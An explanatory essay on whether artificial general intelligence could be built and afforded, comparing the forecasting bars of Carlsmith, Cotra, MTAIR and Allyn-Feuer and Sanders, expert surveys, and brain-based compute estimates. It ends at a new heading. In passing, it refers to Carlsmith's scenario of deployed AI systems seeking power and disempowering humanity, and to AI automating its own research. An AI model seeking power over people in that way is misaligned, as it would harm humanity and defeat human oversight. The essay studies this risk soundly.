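# Whether artificial general intelligence can be built and paid for: how risk analysts assess the first condition

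## What has to be possible, at what price and by what date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers' views on its arrival range from "it is already here" to "it can't happen". Analysts who ask whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe usually first have to settle whether anyone could build the dangerous system by some date, and whether anyone could pay for it. The build condition is the claim that both are possible, whether or not anyone goes ahead.

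The first of six premises in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is that by 2070 "it will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems" with three properties that make them worth worrying about. The later premises, each conditional on the ones before it, run from the incentives to build such systems to an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). Carlsmith gives the first premise a probability of about 65%, so even if all the later ones were certain, the probability of catastrophe by this route and this date could not exceed 65%. For someone who gives the first premise 1%, the limit is 1%, which leaves little need to argue about the others.

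The ceiling covers only one route to harm, since AI that falls short of the bar can still do harm in other ways. It also covers only one date, 2070, which Carlsmith picked because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether the claims come true. He notes that the main arguments don't depend on the systems arriving in any particular period.

"Possible" can mean several things here. A machine is possible in principle if no law of nature forbids it. Carlsmith argues that machines that think better than people meet this test because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit in a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, and computers have none of these limits. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, agree that AGI is possible, and likely at some point. Technical feasibility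 also requires a design that works and the hardware to run it, and affordability requires an actor who could pay for it. Somebody then has to build the machine, and deployment means that people put it to work in large numbers. A crewed Moon landing, for example, was possible in principle in 1800. By the 1960s it was technically feasible, and affordable for perhaps two governments. Crewed landings took place but never became a regular service.

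Forecasters often predict when different stages on that path will be reached, then compare their dates as though they referred to the same stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then checked by the researchers, separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to mixing up the three. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

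### Compute, orders of magnitude and conditional probability

Many assessments of the build condition rely on estimates of computation, measured in FLOP or FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second (some writers confusingly use "FLOPS" for the rate). Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Running compute, or inference compute, is the FLOP/s the finished model needs to run.

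A hypothetical model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train, using hypothetical chips that each do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rent for $2 an hour. One chip would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A thousand chips would finish in under twelve days, and the rent comes to roughly $560,000 either way. If the finished model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to work at the pace of one person, it occupies one chip and costs $2 an hour to run. The developer pays for training once, but the running cost recurs with every hour of work.

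An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If the invented model needed one order of magnitude more compute to run, it would cost $20 an hour and might still undercut an ordinary worker. With two orders more, it would cost $200 an hour and mostly wouldn't. Real estimates are uncertain by far more than that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess there is an 80% chance that AGI's compute needs are within four orders of magnitude of the human brain's in either direction, which makes the top of the range a hundred million times the bottom.

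A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that stated earlier events have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put 60% on somebody inventing the algorithms for their version of AGI by 2043. Given that, they put 40% on somebody also finding a way for such systems to learn faster than humans do. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The 70% they put on AGI escaping derailment by regulation is also conditional. It applies to a world that already has talking, thinking machines at falling prices, and they expect governments in that world to be much readier to step in than governments are now.

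### Four versions of the bar

Analysts start an assessment by specifying the system, the price and the date, and they have done so quite differently. Carlsmith uses APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which built a large diagram of the arguments about AI risk, used high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when a developer could afford the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Allyn-Feuer, a director of AI products at a drug company, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, set the strictest standard of the four in an essay contest entry.

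| Bar | What the system can do | Where the price falls | Date | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS system (Carlsmith) | Beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power; plans; understands what power would do for its plans | "Financially feasible", with no sum attached | 2070 | Someone could build it |
| HLMI (MTAIR) | Almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, or can learn them quickly | A project's budget against the cost of compute | None fixed; the model produces a spread of dates | Hardware and software for at least one route are ready |
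| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution | The training run | A probability for each year | A developer could afford the training |
| Transformative AGI (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | Nearly all valuable human work, physical work included | Under $25 for an hour's work | 2043 | The systems exist and are at work on a large scale |

The capability part of Carlsmith's bar is deliberately low, so the table doesn't run neatly from the easiest bar at the top to the hardest at the bottom. The system has to outperform the best humans on *some set* of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military or business strategy and persuasion, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. A machine that was superb at hacking and persuasion but hopeless at bookkeeping could meet this requirement, though it would fail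 the HLMI test.

The other two properties, by contrast, make the bar for APS systems harder to meet. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but its model covers only the board. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. An economy full of cheap, narrow tools that don't plan might therefore come close to HLMI without containing a single APS system, so an estimate for one can't simply be used for the other.

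Carlsmith acknowledges that his standard is imprecise and that it includes systems too weak to threaten anybody. He wanted a standard that any dangerous system would have to meet, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If he were to set a more precise threshold, he would prefer machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks systems could become dangerous before they reach it.

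Cotra's bar is awkward for a different reason, which is that it defines the system by its effect. Carlsmith objects to using "transformative" for his own purposes on this ground. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly count as transformative, but that is the outcome he is investigating, so it can't also be the starting condition. There is also a practical gap between training a system and transforming the economy. A developer might be able to pay for the training run but end up with a model too expensive to run widely, in which case the economy would not change much. An affordable training run therefore gives a forecaster grounds to expect only a system that *could* transform the economy if people used it.

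Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered a contest, run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, that defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". The judges put the chance of somebody developing it by the start of 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.4%. The estimates differ partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to mean that the systems must exist and be in use at scale by the deadline, which the wording on cost and training doesn't obviously require. On their reading, self-driving vehicles that eliminate every driving job would not count by themselves, and nor would language models as good as humans at reading and writing.

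The deadline also has a large effect on the estimate. If, for illustration, the chance of APS systems becoming feasible were the same every year from 2021, Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 would mean about 2% a year, and a little under 40% by 2043. Carlsmith doesn't assume a constant chance, and a real forecast would give some years a higher chance than others. But a reader who compares 65% with 0.4% and concludes that the forecasters disagree by a factor of 160 has ignored the 27 years between their deadlines, as well as the difference in price.

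### One act, or a great deal of work

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their strict price limit by distinguishing two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, a superintelligent system performs an exceptional act, generally beyond human ability, that it needs to perform only once, such as attacking humanity with nanorobots or viruses. In the second, machines do ordinary, already possible work in bulk until they have displaced human labour or taken over more than that. They argue that cost and the ability to do a wide range of other jobs are irrelevant to the first kind, but that cost matters enormously to the second, since few employers will replace a $25 worker with a $2,500 machine. They believe the contest's judges are worried about bulk work, so they set their price limit accordingly.

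The idea is older than their essay. Luke Muehlhauser, in a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy last updated in 2016, suggested three different tests for three different purposes:

- For HLMI in general, the machine would match the median worker in 95% of occupations at up to 10,000 times that worker's cost.
- For effects on the job market, it would replace median workers in 70% of occupations at human cost.
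- For loss of control, it would match the 90th-percentile worker in a chosen few fields, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, "at any cost".

At ten thousand times $25 an hour, a machine would cost $250,000 an hour, or about half a billion dollars for a human working year. A government could pay that for a handful of machines but could not staff an economy with them. To that extent, it makes sense to separate the question of whether AGI can be built from the question of whether it can be paid for.

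Calling the price "irrelevant" is too strong, though. The cost of an act is the hourly price multiplied by the hours it takes, and an unprecedented act might take many. Suppose designing a new weapon took ten million hours of expert-level work (an invented figure). That would cost $250 million at $25 an hour, $25 billion at $2,500 an hour, and $2.5 trillion at Muehlhauser's upper limit, which nobody is going to spend in secret. The hourly price is irrelevant only if the system is so capable that it needs few hours, which is an extra assumption. Somebody also has to pay for training in every case, which is a reason to apply the price condition to training, as Cotra did, if the worry is a single act.

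Work that is neither a single act nor the whole economy, such as AI research, is harder to fit into the division. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons why AI companies may automate their own research before most other work: it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, it brings a large competitive edge, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. In some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI is doing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

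The companies are already buying a lot of this kind of labour. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday as of November 2026, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code going into its codebase. These figures come from the companies and measure effort and output. They cover the execution of research and don't show who decides what is worth doing. The $25 test doesn't fit this bulk work, because a company racing for the best model could rationally pay far more than that for an hour of good research. The work can therefore grow large while the machines remain too expensive to replace a shop assistant.

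Help from AI may also lower the price, because expensive systems could find ways to make cheaper ones. A system that fails the $25 test could then help a later one pass it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered such help but didn't expect much of it for hardware, because the energy efficiency of chips is already approaching the limits set by semiconductor physics. That seems a fair reason for doubt about chips, but it applies less to better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations a task needs.

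Carlsmith's scenario also falls between a single act and mass deployment. In it, deployed systems seek power and do damage that adds up across many of them. This takes more than one machine, but it doesn't require robots in every warehouse or a machine for every job. The running price has to be low enough for wide use in work that matters. The division between one act and mass deployment is better understood as a scale, because the hourly price matters more when a danger requires more work. Each danger's place on that scale has to be argued case by case.

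The answer makes a large difference to the probability, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates show. Their two steps on algorithms and learning together come to 24%. They give a 16% chance that running costs will fall below $25 an hour, which lowers the total to just under 4%. The need for good cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip and power production, and no derailment by wars, regulation or other events lowers it further to 0.4%. Someone who fears an exceptional act by an expensive machine should therefore start closer to 24%, minus some allowance for wars and regulation. This is a rough use of their numbers, which they estimated for a different question. But 24% is not very far from the "little under 40%" that the constant-rate sum gave for APS systems by the same year. The systems differ and the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the gap between 65% and 0.4% comes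 from the date, the price and the demand for deployment, and less from disagreement about how clever machines will get.

### What the wording does to expert surveys

Surveys of researchers show how much the same group's forecasts depend on the choice of target. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* on the method lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the main dates.

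Respondents to this survey gave a 50% chance that HLMI, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, would exist by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years later. For an argument with a 2070 deadline, like Carlsmith's, these answers make the build condition more likely than not under the first wording and less likely than not under the second.

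The gap is puzzling because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to take over every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, writing about the 2023 round, where the dates were 2047 and 2116, explain that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would account for some delay. But as Portfolio words it, the question is about when machines *can* take over every occupation. That is a matter of feasibility, so deployment shouldn't affect the answer. The researchers who ran the survey say that the reason for the gap is unclear and that differences in definition and framing may contribute. One guess is that people think of "every task" in the abstract, while "every occupation" makes them picture a surgeon or a nursery teacher.

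The inconsistency, whatever its cause, was already present in the survey's first results, which Carlsmith cites. Depending on how the question was put, the median researcher gave machines that beat humans at every task more than a 30% or more than a 50% chance by 2066. Full automation of labour got 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought the answers too inconsistent to give the specific numbers much weight. Sarma and colleagues find that framing can move the date by ten to fifteen years even within a single definition. The HLMI date moved 19 years between survey rounds, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. A change of target has therefore shifted the answer about three times as far as eight years of progress in AI did.

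There are other reasons not to rely on the 2042 date. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and its analysis includes 1,580 of those replies. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underweights people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the conferences it used to find researchers. The answers also date from December 2024, a long time ago in this field. Researchers asked today might well give earlier dates, but it is less clear that they would close the gap between their dates for tasks and for occupations.

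The condition is easiest to meet when it sets no limit on price. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. The definition did not mention cost. On that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and only 3.9% said that nobody can build it. The poll is too small to support much, but the 22.3% don't contradict Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who explicitly allowed for superhuman AGI that fails their test because it is too expensive.

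Anthropic's own survey of its staff and the American public, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), comes nearest to measuring the contrast between one remarkable act and a mass of ordinary work. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and a little over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job. Among the public, 39% of adults expected the discovery, and 5% of workers expected AI to be able to do that much of their job. The ratio of the first figure to the second is nearly eight to one among the public and less than two to one among staff. People may give lower answers about their own job because they see it as more than a list of tasks, or because they are bad at imagining their own replacement. The survey also covers capability but not cost, so it doesn't show how many of the 91% think such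 a discovery would be cheap.

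## How much computation the system would need

Estimating what a system would cost requires a rough idea of how much compute it needs, which can't be measured before the system exists. Most analysts have therefore started from the human brain, the only object known to have general intelligence, but they disagree enormously about how much compute it implies. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, Cotra's estimates of training compute alone range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, which Google had already exceeded in 2022, to about 10⁵⁰, which nobody will ever be able to buy with current technology.

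### What a brain does in a second

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

Carlsmith's "mechanistic" method counts the brief electrical spikes that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second on average, largely because the brain's energy supply couldn't support much more. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition and therefore one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike for complications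 raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation for learning and for determining whether each neuron fires, and both come out at roughly the same size.

The "functional" method starts from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina. He assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries ten detections of edges or motion a second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations, which gives 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain (by weight, volume, neurons or synapses) gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computation, and the same scaling then gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith puts less weight on all of these estimates because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and the networks may be much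 bigger than the job requires.

A third approach, the "limit" method, comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this limit to FLOP/s requires assuming that a single FLOP can replace whatever the brain does for each bit it erases. Several of the experts found this easy to believe, because one spike dissipates more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The "communication" method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and assumes that the ratio of communication to computation is similar in both. One such estimate, by AI Impacts, is between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith didn't vet it.

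Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the human brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also asks readers to treat these estimates as tentative, which seems right. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith could find no simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations.

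### From one brain to a training run

These estimates cover the computation needed to run a model. Training takes much more, because the model is run over and over while being adjusted. In her 2020 draft, Cotra turned the brain estimates into training estimates by asking how much computation went into "training" a brain, assuming developers would use the methods of 2020. That question can be read in several ways, so she used six anchors and weighted each. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised the values in 2022.

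| Anchor | How the total arises | Central value (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s × seconds in 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | FLOP per subjective second × data points × 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The long-horizon sum, for a model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
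| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | FLOP/s of an average ancestor × ancestors alive × seconds since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Other accounts of the draft give the short horizon 20% and the long one 15%, which would lower the overall estimate slightly.

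The lifetime anchor assumes that training the system would take about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI gives Cotra's own figure as 10²⁷ before her last adjustments and 10²⁸ after them. She went higher because human engineers' designs are generally less efficient than nature's, and because a very low requirement would have implied a substantial chance that systems on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, would transform the economy, which AlphaStar did not do.

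Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors. They assume a model that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. The number of data points the model must learn from depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Cotra estimates this relationship from scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how performance improves with size, data and compute.

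What remains is the horizon length, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, this is a second or so. For running a business it might be months. With a round figure of 10¹⁴ data points and a horizon in the middle of the medium range, at 30,000 subjective seconds or a little over eight hours, the sum is

10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 10¹⁴ data points × 3 × 10⁴ subjective seconds = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

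The model would have gone through nearly 100 billion years of subjective experience. The total falls to 3 × 10³¹ with a horizon of 30 seconds and rises to 3 × 10³⁷ with a horizon of 30 million seconds, about a year. Both totals are within a factor of about three of the central values in the table. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. It can multiply the total by a billion, and nobody could look up its value.

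The genome anchor also assumes that running the system takes about as much compute as a brain, but it assumes far fewer parameters, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte. Fewer parameters need fewer data points, so the total is 10³³ FLOP even with a long horizon. The evolution anchor counts all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode. Over 500 million years, a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP implies roughly 6,000 FLOP/s per animal, close to one operation a second for each of the worm's 7,000 or so connections. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the total as 10⁴⁵, and a difference of about that size is to be expected in this kind of estimate.

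If the weights are added up starting from the anchor that requires the least computation, the total passes 50% within the medium horizon, at around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten notes that the strange anchors at either end roughly cancel, so dropping everything except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

### Five orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They present this as the upper end of Carlsmith's range, which they give as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. His range for the mechanistic method is actually 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he thinks the requirement probably doesn't exceed 10²¹. Their estimate is therefore much further from his view than they imply.

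Two assumptions account for the gap. The first, that a real neuron is far more complicated than an artificial one, accounts for about three orders of magnitude. An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one pyramidal neuron, a kind of cell found in the brain's cortex. The second assumption, that a neuron computes each time it could fire, even if it doesn't, accounts for two orders. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that because a neuron could fire 100 times a second, counting one spike a second misses 99% of the computation. They compare this to estimating the size of a file by counting only the 1s.

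Carlsmith had considered both points. He estimated that the Beniaguev network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. But in his table of such results, he says the network imitates a detailed computer model of a neuron with random inputs, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say it imitates laboratory data. He also suspects that networks of this kind are bigger than necessary. A network that can imitate a neuron shows that the computation it uses is enough, but a smaller network might do just as well.

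The file-size comparison also isn't quite fair to him, since he does count the computation for firing decisions, updating each neuron between 100 and 10,000 times a second. But he doesn't update each *synapse* that often. His count is right if a synapse only adds something when a spike arrives, because a computer can skip it the rest of the time. The count is too low if synapses also do important work between spikes, and he says that updating them every millisecond would bring the starting point to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. Neuroscientists haven't settled which is the better picture.

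A more basic reason to doubt the higher figure is that counting low-level parts can give absurd answers. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics chip that has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, when it really performs about 10¹⁴. The error is a factor of 200,000, roughly the size of the whole disagreement about the brain. The example shows that a task doesn't necessarily need a lot of computation just because the system doing it has complicated parts. It doesn't prove that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have made the same mistake, and Carlsmith accepts that a simple model could also leave out something essential.

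For training, they offer two estimates:

- A brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s running for 30 years does about 10³⁰ FLOP. This is the lifetime anchor with a bigger brain.
- The chip company Cerebras estimated 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons and by 10,000 for the amount of data a person takes in while growing up. Another factor of ten removes Cerebras's assumption that the model could skip nine tenths of its connections, and the total is 8 × 10³⁴.

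They trust the second more. The resulting range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ isn't high by Cotra's standards, and covers her short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon values. Their system would need more computation per second than hers, but they expect its training to be much shorter, because they think AGI could learn from one long stream of experience, as people do, without trillions of separate examples. The five orders of magnitude therefore matter mainly to the hourly cost of running a trained system.

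A newborn brain isn't blank, and the lifetime sum leaves out the evolution that shaped it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that the genome contains only billions of bits, too few to hold the results of vastly more computation than one brain performs. This defence has a weak point, because a short answer can still take a great deal of computation to find. The combination of a 20-digit lock fits on a scrap of paper, but finding it by trial could take 10²⁰ attempts. If evolution found the genome's short recipe only after a long search, developers would have to repeat some of that search or find the recipe another way.

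### Whether biology constrains the design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that AGI could kill everyone, rejects such estimates altogether. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a mostly imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988, when Moravec projects strong AI for about 2010.

Yudkowsky objects that evolution and engineers use resources differently. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, and he thinks the brain's FLOP/s and evolution's total FLOP are no better as guides. The compute AGI needs depends on what its builders know, and one good idea could cut it by many orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten compares this to aeroplanes, which couldn't be built in 1900 but could in 1920. Yudkowsky still expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers facing a thirty-year wait for one method to work would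 find another.

Defenders of the anchors mostly concede that the estimates don't give a specific date. Epoch AI notes that training one giant model with 2020 methods is an unusually brute-force way to build AGI, so the year when it becomes affordable can serve as a "soft upper bound" on the year of AGI by any route. Cotra thought her model gave too little probability to success by the later dates, since the field would probably have found other paths by then. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he had earlier called it the best available way to make a best guess, while admitting that its complexity was a drawback and that it had a much shorter history than climate modelling.

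Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and included it in the dialogue. He answers that if new ideas will predictably beat the brute-force method, a forecast centred on that method will predictably give too late a date. And if not knowing how to build AGI raises the computation needed by more orders of magnitude than the anchors allow for, the upper bound fails too. Both arguments are valid, but neither establishes how large the error is, and a bound can still be useful to someone who would otherwise expect AGI in the next century.

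The anchors also differ in how well they serve as upper bounds. The brain is evidence that a physical process can do the work with a modest amount of energy, and this puts an upper bound on the compute needed to run the system, if its software can be as good as the brain's. The lifetime anchor doesn't bound training compute in the same way, because it leaves out evolution. Only the evolution anchor includes the entire search, and at 10⁴¹ FLOP or more it is too loose for planning.

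By 2026, events had partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten finds that progress has mostly followed the scaling laws, as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm of the sort Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But Yudkowsky had also argued that deep learning would either succeed quickly or be replaced by something else, and that AGI would arrive before 2050 in both cases. Quick success for deep learning now looks much more likely than it did when he wrote that.

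### Estimates that start from AI

Some methods estimate the computation from measurements of AI systems rather than of the brain. Epoch AI's direct approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu set out in 2023, uses the scaling laws for language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. Loss falls steadily as training compute rises, but it has a floor above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess above that floor measures how much the model's text differs from a human's.

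With a smaller excess, a judge has to read more before telling the two apart. For an ideal judge, the number of tokens needed to reach given odds is roughly

tokens = ln(odds) ÷ (loss − floor).

If a model can write text as long as a scientific paper and the judge can't tell it from a person's writing, the model can presumably do the intellectual work of writing such papers. The compute needed for this is meant as an upper bound, because a machine might do excellent science without writing like a person.

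Under the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP leaves an excess of about 0.11, so an ideal judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 42 tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the excess, so making the judge need ten times as many tokens takes about three million times the compute. A paper of 10,000 tokens would therefore need more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, roughly the total estimated for evolution. But real judges are far worse than ideal ones. If a human expert needs 50 times as much text (an invented figure), the requirement drops to a little over 10³⁰ FLOP. The method avoids estimates about synapses and nematodes, but this one assumption about human readers changes its answer by eleven orders of magnitude.

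Analysts can also plot benchmark scores against compute and extend the curve to human level. This method uses real test results, but benchmarks have maximum scores, and a perfect score doesn't show that a system can do a job. Extrapolating from task length aims to reflect real work more closely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this task length doubles roughly every four months.

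The forecaster then has to choose how long a horizon would be enough. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. Going from 16 hours to one working month takes three or four doublings, and to three working months about five, which would take 14 to 20 months if the trend holds. But the threshold is a guess, and the trend may not continue. A 50% success rate on tidy software tasks may also indicate much less ability than the same rate on ordinary work.

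### The anchors against the models of 2026

The leading companies generally don't publish the training compute of their newest models, so a figure for 2026 has to be extrapolated. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten takes a growth rate of 3.6 times a year from Epoch's later data. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

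Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a comparison with them should use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. On the same data, effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and six years of growth at that rate gives about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since it assumes that efficiency gains on language models carry over to whatever a transformative system has to learn.

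Even so, 2026 models have probably passed the central value of the lifetime anchor by about one order of magnitude. If 10²⁸ FLOP were enough, some developer should already have trained a transformative model. No model has yet had an effect like the industrial revolution's, but this isn't decisive because the effect would lag behind the training. Its absence is stronger evidence against the lower part of the lifetime range than against the idea as a whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's version requires 10³⁰ FLOP of physical compute, assuming good algorithms are already available, which is still more than a thousand times what 2026 models have used.

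Cotra's horizon is the length of experience it takes, during training, to tell whether a change helped, while METR's is the length of task that a finished model can complete. Astral Codex Ten conflates the two when it assesses the horizon anchors. It argues that the shortest is now ruled out, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not AGI. It also considers a horizon of years unlikely to be necessary, since most human projects are shorter or can be divided up.

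A 16-hour task falls in Cotra's medium range. If a model could only learn such tasks from feedback on the same timescale, and had to be the size she supposed, training it would have taken about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Developers seem to have trained models to do such tasks with about 10²⁹ effective FLOP, a few hundred thousand times less. Much of that training consisted of predicting the next token, where the feedback is almost immediate, so apparently a good deal of competence at long tasks can come from training on short ones. This is a reason to give the long horizon less weight. It also leaves the short-horizon estimate more plausible than Astral Codex Ten suggests, because that estimate called for 10³² FLOP and nobody has used that much yet.

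The task-length trend implies an even lower requirement. If effective compute keeps growing at the same rate for the 14 to 20 months in that extrapolation, it will reach between 2 × 10³⁰ and 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about four orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution. But a system built with that much effective compute would only meet the AI Futures team's threshold for speeding up AI research, which is lower than Cotra's threshold and much lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

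Testing present models this way cannot show that AGI needs as much computation as the evolution anchor estimates, because that figure, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is nearly a trillion times more than anyone has used, even in effective terms. Building AGI with 10³¹ or 10³³ FLOP would refute the estimate. A long run of failures would support it, if each larger model did better on its tests but still could not do the work.

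## Whether a developer could afford to train it

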